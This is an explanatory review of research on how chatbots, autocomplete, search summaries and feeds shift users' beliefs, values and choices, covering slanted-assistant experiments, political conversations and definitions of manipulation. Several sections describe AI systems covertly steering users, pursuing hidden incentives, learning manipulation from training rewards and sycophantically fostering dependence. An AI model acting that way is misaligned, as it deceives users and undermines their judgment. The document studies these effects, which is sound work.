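# How Widely Used AI Systems Influence Their Users' Beliefs and Values

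## What it means for an AI system to steer people

An AI system steers people when it causes a systematic change in what they believe, value or choose. The change may be planned or unnoticed, and it may be good or bad. A chatbot that talks thousands of smokers into quitting steers them. So does a writing assistant whose suggested phrases favour one side of a debate, if the people who accept the phrases come to agree with that side. Steering requires the same tilt across many answers, so one odd answer that influences one person does not count.

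Four kinds of product matter most here. Writing tools suggest words as a person types, search engines now place a written summary above their links, chatbots hold conversations, and ranked feeds set the order in which a person sees posts or videos.

### Where the behaviour comes from

Writing tools, search summaries and chatbots all run on language models, which are programs that predict text. A developer first feeds the program an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the internet, and adjusts its internal numbers until it guesses the next word well. The model learns grammar, facts and habits of argument this way. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that models seem to learn both persuasive and manipulative behaviour from internet text. If most of the writing on a question takes one side, the model's answers may well take that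 side too.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Preference training turns it into an assistant. In a common version, people read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and a second model learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model to make answers with high predicted scores more likely. This training strengthens whatever the raters like, which can include a confident tone or agreement with their opinions.

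The system prompt takes effect when someone uses the product. It contains standing instructions, such as to keep answers short or not to endorse candidates, which the company running the product places before the conversation. Users usually do not see these instructions, and the company can rewrite them in minutes without retraining anything.

The system that ranks a feed can affect what people read without writing any of it. When someone opens the app, the system gathers hundreds of candidate posts and predicts, for each one, the chance that this user will click on it, the chance that they will share it, and how many minutes they will spend watching it. The operator gives each reaction a weight, and the system puts the posts with the highest weighted totals at the top. Suppose a share counts five times as much as a click. A post with a 10% chance of a click and a 4% chance of a share scores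 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, so it ranks above a post with a 25% chance of a click and no chance of a share, which scores 0.25. The system then uses the user's actual reactions to make its next predictions.

### Effect, objective and intention

Someone who complains that an AI system "pushes an agenda" could be describing an effect (people who use it end up thinking or acting differently), an objective (the system scores better in training if it changes people) or an intention (somebody at the company wanted the change). Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

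A cooking chatbot might lead its users to buy less meat because it imitates the recipe writing it learned from, which describes vegetables more favorably than beef. This would be an effect without steering, since no training score depended on what users ate and nobody at the company considered the effect on their diets.

Suppose instead that the company trains the chatbot on how often users return, and new vegetarians return more often because they need new recipes. The objective now rewards converting people to vegetarianism, but with too little data, the chatbot may never learn to do so, leaving users' diets unchanged. A third company has a vegetarian founder who adds a line to the system prompt asking the chatbot to praise lentils, but users ignore the praise. The founder clearly intends to influence users, but the objective doesn't reward changing them, and their diets stay the same.

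Carroll and colleagues state the point about objectives in general terms. An incentive for some behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the score a system receives in training, and a system with an incentive may still fail to act on it because it has seen too little data or lacks the capacity. The time span over which training counts rewards matters as well, since no recommender can make a person addicted in a single step. An incentive is not necessary either: a model with random settings could, with absurdly low probability, behave as manipulatively as any system can. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless expect training incentives to account for a significant portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice, which is a good reason to look at objectives before anyone has measured an effect. (Researchers also use a stricter, formal notion, the influence incentive, under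 which every best-scoring way of behaving changes the person's preferences.)

If steering requires intention, it is unclear whose intention counts. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis of chatbots, considers the intention of the designers, of the product or service, and of the user. It also considers replacing intention with a test of what harm somebody could have foreseen, as in negligence law. A cooking company that did not set out to change its customers' diets, but watched them shift for a year and left its model alone, could by then see what was happening.

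Some researchers attribute intent to the system itself. Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent when one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about minds or moral status and does not excuse the designers. One test they discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the system adapts to keep its influence over a person. A system could pass that test even if everyone who built it would be appalled by the result.

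### Baselines

An effect is the difference between what happened and a baseline, meaning what would have happened otherwise. Without a specified baseline, an AI system's influence on people has no definite size and may not have a definite direction.

The easiest baseline is the same person at an earlier date. Carroll and colleagues see serious problems with it, because people change without anyone manipulating them and many changes are welcome, such as when a news recommender keeps a reader informed. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate how a person would have changed without a recommender.

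Consider a woman who asks a chatbot whether to move her father, aged 84 and unsteady on his feet, into a care home. Suppose researchers find 400 people in her position and split them at random into four groups of 100. One group gets no advice. The others spend half an hour with a search engine, a friend or the chatbot. A week later the researchers count how many in each group plan to choose the care home. The figures here are invented:

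| Source of advice | Plan to choose the care home | Chatbot's effect against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | +12 points |
| Web search | 60 of 100 | −8 points |
| A friend | 52 of 100 | 0 |
| Chatbot | 52 of 100 | (not applicable) |

So whether the chatbot pushes people towards care homes, away from them, or neither depends on what it replaces. The first row applies to people who would otherwise have asked nobody, and the second applies if chatbots are mainly replacing search engines. The zero in the third row may be misleading, because half of people's friends may have argued for the care home and half against, while the chatbot gave everybody much the same answer.

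The "no advice" group is also influenced. A tired family with no advice tends to leave things as they are. Carroll and colleagues cite organ donation forms, where making donation the default greatly increases registrations because of inertia and the effort of changing a default. Whether any answer to the woman could be neutral is a separate dispute.

Baselines also change over time. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said the company had merged AI Overviews, its written summaries, and AI Mode, its conversational search, into a single search experience. People in the web search group may therefore spend much of their half hour reading text written by a language model, and the friend may have consulted a chatbot beforehand. Web search could be a quite different baseline in a 2022 experiment and in a 2026 repeat of it.

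### Beliefs, value priorities and choices

The chatbot's answer could change the woman's beliefs, her value priorities or her choices. She might come to think another fall is more likely than she had supposed. She might keep her estimate of the risk but start to put her father's safety above his wish to stay in his own house. Or she might sign the contract. Any of these can happen alone. The donation form changes what people do without giving them a new reason, and a family convinced of the merits of care homes may still be unable to pay for one.

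To measure beliefs, researchers ask people how likely something is, or how strongly they agree with a statement, before and after they use the system. They then compare the shift with that of a group randomly assigned to the baseline. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a study of an interface that discloses a chatbot's manipulative tactics to its user, measures belief shift. It builds on work by Shen and colleagues, who found that chatbots pursuing hidden incentives produced measurable short-term changes in users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. A shift that shows up five minutes after a conversation may be gone in a month, so researchers need a later survey to tell whether it lasts.

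Value priorities are harder to measure. Nearly everyone agrees that safety and independence matter, so a survey scale from "agree" to "disagree" reveals little. Researchers learn more by making people weigh these values against each other. They ask people to rank a list, divide 100 points among safety, independence and cost, or choose repeatedly between imaginary care arrangements. From the repeated choices, they can calculate how much weight each consideration carries.

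Researchers can best measure choices by observing them directly, for example by recording which option a person clicks, how much money they give away, or whether they sign. A stated plan, like the one in the care home experiment, is a weaker substitute. Asking people whether the system influenced them is worse still because, as Carroll and colleagues note, they may misunderstand how the system works, and the question itself may incline them to say yes.

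Beliefs and values sometimes overlap ("he would be miserable there" is a bit of both), but the distinction is useful because a change in values also changes the standard by which a person judges that change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a mathematical model in which a person's evaluation of the same event can depend on the preferences they hold at the time. The woman who now puts safety first will probably approve of the advice that led her to do so, but she might not have approved beforehand. A satisfaction survey after the conversation would record only her later judgment.

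### Counsel and manipulation

Steering people includes both counsel, like a doctor's warning, and manipulation, like a swindler's patter. Counsel is influence that people regard as legitimate, such as true information or good reasons. Manipulation is influence that is illegitimate because of how it works, for example because it deceives people or bypasses their judgment. Some cases are clearly one or the other, but many are disputed.

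Many attempts to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence rely on concealment. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective that is hidden from the user. The reasoning is that people cannot consent to influence they do not notice, and may fail to resist it. By that standard, a chatbot manipulates a woman if it steers her towards a care home because its owner secretly earns a commission on each place, even if everything it tells her is true.

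*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) objects that manipulation can happen openly, and gives guilt trips as the classic example. A chatbot hides nothing when it tells the woman that no loving daughter would put her father in a home. Concealment can also be too broad a criterion. Most people have little idea how a feed picks its posts, so almost every feed is covert if the criterion is read loosely.

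Other tests for manipulation also have problems. A test that requires harm could miss the donation form, which may save lives even though it works by bypassing deliberation. But if bypassing deliberation is enough, any story that plays on the emotions might count as manipulation. Requiring an intention to manipulate would exclude every system whose influence nobody planned. Some philosophers require only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to reach it. A company that trains a chatbot to increase return visits without checking why people come back might meet that condition.

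### How many people use these systems

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, passed 1 billion weekly users in August 2026 and reached 1.2 billion by late September, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. Google's chatbot app, Gemini, had more than 1 billion monthly users by October, up from 650 million a year before, according to Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026). Meta claimed in May 2025 that Meta AI, which is built into WhatsApp and Instagram, had 1 billion monthly users, and it has published no total since. In July 2026, Pichai said that AI Mode in Google Search had more than 1 billion monthly users. For a sense of how far feeds reach, he also said that over 1.7 billion people watched videos related to that summer's World Cup on YouTube, which relies heavily on ranked recommendations.

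These counts overlap and companies calculate them differently, but their order of magnitude is not in doubt. For May 2026, the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated 662 million monthly users for Gemini, while Google announced 900 million. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT now receives about one search-like query for every five that Google does, but OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison.

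With this many users, an effect too small for any one of them to notice can still change many people's views. If 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users ask about a contested question, that is 12 million people. If the answers change the minds of 2% of them, compared with whatever they would have consulted instead, 240,000 people end up with a different view. An experiment with 400 participants would very likely miss an effect of two percentage points.

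## How writing tools and search summaries shift opinions

Autocomplete is the best-studied example of a writing tool that influences its users. When the writer pauses, a suggested sentence appears in grey after the cursor, and pressing the tab key accepts it. Email programs and word processors have offered this for years, mostly for uncontroversial phrases. Researchers have also tested the effect of suggestions that consistently favor one side of an issue, such as the death penalty or school testing.

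### From suggestion to opinion

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) traced the process through interviews with 19 people who had just written a short post on whether social media is good for society. An assistant with a built-in slant had made suggestions while they wrote. The interviewer replayed each session on screen, stopped at the suggestions and asked what the person had been thinking.

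A suggestion first takes over the writer's attention. Writers normally start by searching their memory for experiences and arguments, and the participants had begun to do so when the grey text appeared. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," one said. From then on, they were mostly deciding whether they agreed with the suggested sentence, which takes less effort than thinking of one.

Many participants accepted a suggested sentence if it didn't contradict their views or if they admired the prose. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted points about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong".

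After accepting a suggested sentence, writers usually kept its idea but swapped in words they use more often and added examples from their own lives. A suggestion could also set the subject when writers rejected it, as two participants wanted to argue with suggestions they disliked. Participants generally felt in control because they could delete anything, but they had no say in which ideas the assistant suggested.

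Bhat and colleagues also analysed keystroke logs from 1,291 sessions of an earlier experiment. Although people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it, they finished only about 7.5% sooner than people writing alone. They typed less but seem to have spent much of the time saved reading and judging suggestions. People with a favourable assistant also wrote more about global connections, while those with a critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness.

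Most people don't notice the last step, when the text shifts the writer's own opinion. Interviews are therefore a poor way to study it, and researchers need a control group instead.

### The autocomplete experiments

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to reply to a discussion post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those without help to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

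A survey afterwards asked participants for their own view. In the control group, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant. The two assistants shifted answers by 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). At that size, a random person from the assisted group would be closer to the assistant's side than a random person from the control group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect.

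Haste may explain part of the effect, since paid participants might accept any suggestion to finish quickly, and those who rushed wrote posts that leaned further towards the assistant's side. But the posts of those who spent four to six minutes on the task also favoured that side, and only 11.5% of all sentences came entirely from the assistant. A more serious weakness is that Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, for fear of committing people to an answer. They could therefore compare groups but not measure how individuals' opinions changed.

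*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 participants in all. The researchers preregistered both experiments, filing their plans before collecting data. Dolan (2026) describes both designs in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. The control group wrote alone. A second group received autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words, written by GPT-3.5, in favour of testing. A third read a fixed list of the model's arguments before writing without autocomplete. On a five-point scale, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point more in favour of testing than the control group. Reading the list shifted people's views less. About 30% of the autocomplete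 group never accepted a suggestion, and their views shifted too.

The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. Each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. This time the researchers had asked for everyone's opinion weeks beforehand. People with the assistant shifted from their earlier answers towards the position it suggested, while the control group did not. The effect is therefore not limited to one topic, political direction or model.

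Few participants noticed the slant in the assistant's suggestions. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, when someone writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", the assistant completed the sentence by saying that it should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment. Roughly three-quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. In the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants noticed an imbalance when the suggestions matched their view, compared with 30% when the suggestions opposed it.

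### Why the writer's opinion moves

People may come to believe what they say, and psychologists have two theories of why. In self-perception theory, people work out their own attitudes partly from what they have done, so someone who has written three sentences in favour of testing concludes that they support it. In dissonance theory, a mismatch between what people wrote and what they think makes them uncomfortable, and they reduce it by adjusting what they think. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) cites related findings that people who tailor a message later remember its subject in line with what they wrote.

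Some of the effect probably came from good arguments in the suggestions that the writer hadn't considered. But the fixed list also contained the model's arguments, and it moved people less. The timing in the 2023 experiment doesn't fit this explanation well either. If the arguments had gradually won people over, their posts should have drifted towards the assistant's side as they went on. Jakesch and colleagues instead found that the posts leaned that way from the first sentence, by about the same amount throughout.

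Suggestions could also shift opinions by directing writers' attention, even if the writers encounter no new argument and endorse nothing. A writer who has spent several minutes looking at the case for testing will recall it more easily when answering the survey. In an interview with Bhat and colleagues, one person described a similar effect, saying that the suggestions led to "thinking less about the pros" of social media.

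People who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions provide the best evidence that it shifts opinions by drawing attention to certain subjects, since they did not put its words into their essays. Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none should, if anything, have started further from its position than average. But they may still have written about the subjects it raised, so their own writing may also have shifted their opinions.

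Williams-Ceci and colleagues take the list's weaker effect as a sign that writing the views into one's own text matters. That is plausible, but autocomplete also shows the argument again at every pause, while people read a list once. An experiment in which people saw live suggestions but could not accept them would help separate the two explanations. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team had not designed its experiments to isolate a mechanism.

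### Warnings

In their second experiment, Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some participants about the tool's slant before they wrote and told others straight afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. If the shift had happened because writers mistook a partisan tool for a neutral one, telling them about the slant should have reduced it.

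Warnings have also failed to change how people treat text from ordinary writing assistants. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had people write a paragraph of political opinion and then edit an AI version until it reflected their view. In one of their studies, some of the 669 writers first had to click through a notice, such as one stating that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. They edited the AI text no more often than writers who saw no notice, and they were just as likely to prefer it to their own.

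Warnings about bias can work in conversations with chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans discussed economic policy with ChatGPT, and telling people that the model was politically biased made it less persuasive. The strongest warning was much more pointed than a general notice about bias, because it linked OpenAI's chief executive to the party the participant opposed. A chatbot that argues is also easy to treat as an opponent, whereas autocomplete offers sentences in the writer's own voice, such as one that begins "In my view", so by the end of the essay the writer may no longer see a separate speaker to distrust.

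### Summaries above search results

Search summaries can affect people only through reading, since their readers don't write anything. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 Americans a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic listed the same twelve results in random order, with four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Most pages also had a 100-word summary at the top or in the middle, written by GPT-4o with instructions to cover only the benefits or only the harms.

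The summaries contained only information already in the results, and people spent about the same time on the page with or without one. The difference was that a summary repeated one side's points in a fluent paragraph. The table gives the effect of a summary compared with the same page without one. Each outcome uses a six-point scale, and positive numbers mean a shift in favour of the product or practice.

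| Outcome | Benefits summary | Harms summary | Stronger at the top than in the middle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude (is it good or bad?) | +0.38 | −0.40 | Yes |
| Intention to use or consume it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| View of policy on it | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 | No significant difference |

Both kinds of summary changed attitudes by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The evidence of effects on intentions and policy views comes mainly from the harms summaries, but the difference between the two kinds of summary was too uncertain to count as a finding. A summary's position on the page affected only attitudes. Xu and colleagues had expected whatever came first on the page to anchor all three outcomes. They suggest that people rely less on position when a judgement has more serious consequences.

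Benefits summaries had more effect on people who said they knew little about the topic. This is a concern because people often search for topics they know little about. However, participants looked at a page they had not asked for and could not click on any of the results, whereas someone deciding whether to give a child raw milk might open several.

### The lean of ordinary tools

In all these experiments on autocomplete and search, the researchers told the model which side to take. A typical grammar tool gets no such instruction, so *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models take sides when told to leave the opinion alone. For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a comparable feature for improving users' posts, which it has since withdrawn.

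The study used nine models from five families, including Llama, Gemma and GPT, and texts that people had written about 13 contested topics. Some texts were tweets, which the models had to improve, polish or make more engaging. Others were single arguments, which they had to turn into posts. The system prompt always included an instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning.

To measure the result, Tsirtsis and colleagues trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to place each text on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the opinion after it minus the opinion before it:

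β = y − x

where x is the score of the human text and y the score of the model's version. Suppose a post mildly in favour of feminism scores 0.70 and the edited version scores 0.78. The bias is +0.08. If a post against feminism goes from 0.20 to 0.12, the bias is −0.08, and the two cancel out. Editing that merely makes everyone more emphatic therefore averages out at about zero over a balanced set of posts. An average above zero means that the edits strengthen supporters' posts more than opponents', or soften the opponents'.

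Tsirtsis and colleagues give detailed results for one Gemma model improving tweets. On average, it tilted them in favour of abortion, feminism, acknowledging climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Results were broadly similar for the other models and for the drafting task, which covered topics such as gun control and nuclear energy, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear tilt.

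The model favours both Clinton and Trump, so its tilt is not simply left-wing. Part of the tilt may come from the model sounding positive about whatever a post discusses, or the classifiers may mistake cheerful wording for support. The classifiers judged about 87% of the human tweets correctly, and no human readers checked the size of the tilt. The researchers tested the measure by adding political viewpoints to the system prompt. As the added viewpoint became more conservative, the tilt in favour of abortion shrank and eventually reversed, so the classifiers evidently detect more than cheerful wording.

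A model's stated opinions only partly predict how it tilts the text it edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues had models write a statement on each topic and compared the opinions in those statements with the tilt in their editing. The correlation was r = .41, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so stated opinions account for only about 17% of the variation in tilt (.41 squared). Atheism was the exception to this positive correlation. The models wrote favourable statements about it but tended to tilt other people's posts against it, so an audit based only on stated opinions would have got the direction of the tilt wrong.

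Summaries may also have a political slant. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which four models wrote summaries, meant to be neutral, of political news from centrist outlets. For all four models, the wording of the better summaries was closer to left-leaning than to right-leaning coverage of the same events. Similar wording is weak evidence of a shared opinion, though, because outlets also differ in style.

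Röttger and colleagues found a different distortion in Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT. In their main study, 1,501 British writers gave their views on political proposals, and readers who didn't know AI was involved judged the writers from their texts. With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. This emphasis cancels out in the averages of Tsirtsis and colleagues because it exaggerates writers' positions on both sides, whereas a tilt moves all writers in the same direction.

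Human review did little to stop the exaggeration. Writers edited the AI paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time, often because they thought it expressed their opinion better. Yet most of them had said they did not want to seem more extreme. Instructing the system to preserve the writer's stance made no significant difference. Having it write several versions and choose the one closest to the writer's stance cut the exaggeration by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI text fell from 59% to 49%, because they had liked sounding confident and confident writing tends to sound extreme.

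### Whether ordinary tools move people

These findings show that slanted tools change people's opinions and that ordinary tools are slanted. They don't establish that ordinary tools change people's opinions, though that may be true. Most of the suggestions in the 2023 experiment argued openly for one side, and 86% of the complete sentences the assistant offered supported the side Jakesch and colleagues had chosen. An ordinary edit usually changes how strongly a post argues but not which side it takes, so it shouldn't be expected to move opinions by half a point.

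Writers also use these tools at different stages, autocomplete while they are still deciding what to say and an editing tool after they have finished a post. Writing down a view first may offer some protection against the tool's influence. Naaman told Science News that he now asks AI for help only after putting his own thoughts on paper.

*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing both the political lean in AI-written text and its effect on readers' opinions. Its 1,912 American participants read about two events, the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries that GPT-4o wrote with no political instruction, with a liberal viewpoint or with a conservative one. All the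 summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

Readers of Wikipedia averaged 3.47 and readers of the ordinary GPT-4o summaries averaged 3.57, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Readers of the deliberately liberal summaries averaged 3.67. The model's default lean therefore had about half the effect of a deliberate slant, which is a reason not to assume that everyday products have effects as large as those in the autocomplete experiments.

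The result is fragile, because the ordinary summaries had no significant effect when Shu and colleagues looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. A further analysis found moderate support for there being no effect in these groups. The gap between GPT-4o and Wikipedia could also come from a political lean in either one, but GPT-4o is the likelier source, because the researchers found that it tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way.

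UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a similar effect in shopping. In the study, chatbots' summaries of product reviews had a more positive framing than the originals, and people were 32% more likely to buy the product after reading a summary than after reading the original review. The slant changed people's choices even though they hadn't asked for it, but deciding on a purchase is very different from changing one's mind about abortion.

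The best evidence on writing tools concerns the people who read the text. Röttger and colleagues showed paragraphs from their main study to 7,996 new readers and asked for their opinions before and after reading. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further on a 100-point scale than the writers' own paragraphs did. The advantage rose to 2.9 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and it disappeared where the AI had changed little. Ordinary assistants can therefore affect opinions, but in this study they did so by making each writer more persuasive for that writer's own side. Testing whether they also change the writers' opinions would require repeating Jakesch and colleagues' survey with an assistant that nobody had slanted.

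It is unclear how long these shifts last. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured only short-term effects. Their second experiment spanned weeks, but those weeks came before the writing task, and participants took the final survey right after it. Xu and colleagues and Shu and colleagues also asked for opinions as soon as people had finished reading. A shift that fades overnight would still matter to someone who uses the tool every morning, unless people learn to ignore it. Bhat and colleagues saw signs of both growing reliance and avoidance within a single essay. One participant read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then began pressing tab without reading to the end. Another, a trained writer, got so tired of the interruptions that they typed faster to keep the suggestions from appearing.

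## How ordinary conversations with chatbots shift views and priorities

People often ask chatbots for personal advice, and many act on it. Nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from AI, according to a survey cited by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, summarised in *Tailored to you* (2026), participants talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships.

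Political conversations are much rarer. In late September 2026, weeks before the US midterm elections, about 5.75% of Americans' conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). Only about 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about one in 10,000 asked for a voting recommendation. Even when the subject is political, people mostly want practical help. In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), seeking information, writing and processing documents account for 89.5% of users' political messages.

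The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes one of the rare requests for a recommendation. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, wanted to help stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, in a mayoral primary, and asked Claude for strategic voting options. Claude linked to voter guides and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over a council member, Nithya Raman.

Taylor could see the recommendation and reject it. Influence is harder to notice when a chatbot only lists things to consider, but the chatbot still selects which ones to raise and how much to say about each.

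### Changed priorities without a recommendation

*Deflecting the Value Compass*, a study from September 2026, tested whether a chatbot that recommends nothing can still change what people consider important. Its 200 American participants each wrote advice on three real dilemmas posted on Reddit, all of which set a person's own interests against their ties to other people. One person had to choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live. An 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. A 23-year-old who paid half the household's rent and cared for a sibling with a learning disability had signed a lease on a home two hours away.

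Participants worked through their first and last dilemmas alone. Before writing about the middle one, 150 of them talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The system prompt instructed the model to be a "thinking partner" that helped people reason without recommending an action or promoting any value. Every conversation opened with the same question about what was worth weighing, and people could move on after five messages or ten minutes. The other 50 participants, who served as the baseline, had no conversation and instead read a fixed list of considerations that the researchers had compiled from the same three models' outputs.

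After each dilemma, participants answered 19 questions from the PVQ-RR, a standard questionnaire about values. Each question describes a person, and respondents rate how similar they are to that person from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the answers into a single score:

personal focus = (4·OC + 3·SE) / 7 − (5·CO + 5·ST) / 10

OC is a respondent's average rating for openness to change, SE for self-enhancement (achievement and power), CO for conservation (security and tradition) and ST for self-transcendence (concern for others). Each multiplier is the number of questions in that group. Someone who averages 3.9 on the personal questions and 4.3 on the social ones scores −0.4. A score of zero means the respondent gives equal weight to both.

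All four groups started slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, personal focus had risen by 0.43 points more with ChatGPT than with the fixed text, 0.38 more with Claude and 0.31 more with Gemini. These differences equal 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, and all three chatbot groups ended on the personal side on average. Most of the change came from a rise in self-enhancement. Raw ratings of concern for others barely moved, so participants seem to have given more weight to ambition without caring much less about other people.

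The shift faded within minutes. After the last dilemma, which took about six minutes, the chatbot groups' changes since the start were within 0.1 points of the control group's. The control group's own drift towards personal focus closed about a third of the gap. A change this brief could still matter if it coincides with a decision, and people often consult a chatbot just before making one.

However, the researchers did not score which option participants recommended, so it is unclear whether the new priorities affected their advice. The conversations took 3.7 minutes longer than reading the list, so extra time to think may explain some of the shift. They could also raise new considerations, whereas the list only restated what was already in the dilemma. Participants' ratings of the chatbot's quality, intelligence and trustworthiness did not predict whose priorities had shifted.

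### Voters and policy questions

*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is an early and much-cited study of political influence. During the 2024 US presidential race, when Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic nominee, 695 registered voters discussed the candidates' policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges. Another 240 voters wrote down their own thoughts on political questions. The models had instructions to discuss the policies but not to persuade anyone, yet their replies favoured Biden whichever candidate the voter supported.

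Before and after the conversation, each voter divided 100 points between Biden and Donald Trump. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4. The increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points larger than in the control group, depending on the model. Voters who started at 50 moved the most, to an average of 54.2. Biden's average rose from 8.1 to 10.6 among Trump supporters and stayed at 93.1 among his own.

The paper's best-known figure is larger. Biden's lead among participants who talked with a model grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. This calculation counts anyone who gives Biden more than 50 points as a Biden voter, so an undecided person who moves from 50 to 51 adds a whole vote for him. The average shift is a better measure of how much people changed their minds.

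The models' lean may not fully explain the shifts. Undecided voters moved further when the replies were more favourable to Biden, but Llama 3, the most pro-Biden model, moved Trump supporters the least. Some of them liked Biden even less afterwards, while others moved towards him after conversations they considered fair to both sides.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, which found no such effect. The researchers first measured where 43 models stood on each topic, then chose some of the most liberal and most conservative for three-minute conversations with 1,523 Americans. They told some models only to stay on topic and others to argue for one side. The models without a side to argue moved people's views by −0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from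 zero. Telling models to argue a side added 10.6 points. A chatbot that presented both sides had no more effect than no conversation.

The two findings are less contradictory than they look. Potter and colleagues' models consistently favoured Biden, whereas Aldahoul and colleagues' uninstructed models ended their conversations on the side of their own measured position only half the time, so they had little lean to pass on. The margin of error in the later study also leaves room for an effect of about one percentage point, not far below the shift in the earlier one, although the two studies measured different things. (One asked about candidates and the other about policies.)

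*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) cites another null result from Rathje and colleagues, who found that standard models had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarised issues. Together, these studies suggest that an ordinary political conversation with a chatbot has at most a small effect on average. The most likely exception is undecided people who talk with a model that clearly favours one side.

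### Moral advice

People may accept moral advice more readily than political arguments, because someone facing a dilemma often wants a way out of it. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment in which participants received advice from ChatGPT, either with an argument for it or without one. Some knew the advice came from ChatGPT, while the rest thought it came from a moral advisor. The advice influenced people's judgments with or without an argument. The paper attributes this influence to the dilemma itself rather than to the chatbot's skill at arguing.

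This complicates the idea that giving reasons makes influence legitimate. If people would have followed the advice without reasons, the reasons may only make the influence look more like counsel. The same paper describes ChatGPT's moral advice as arbitrary because the model recommends each course of action about equally often. Such advice can change many individual judgments, but it does not steer users toward one view because it favors neither consistently.

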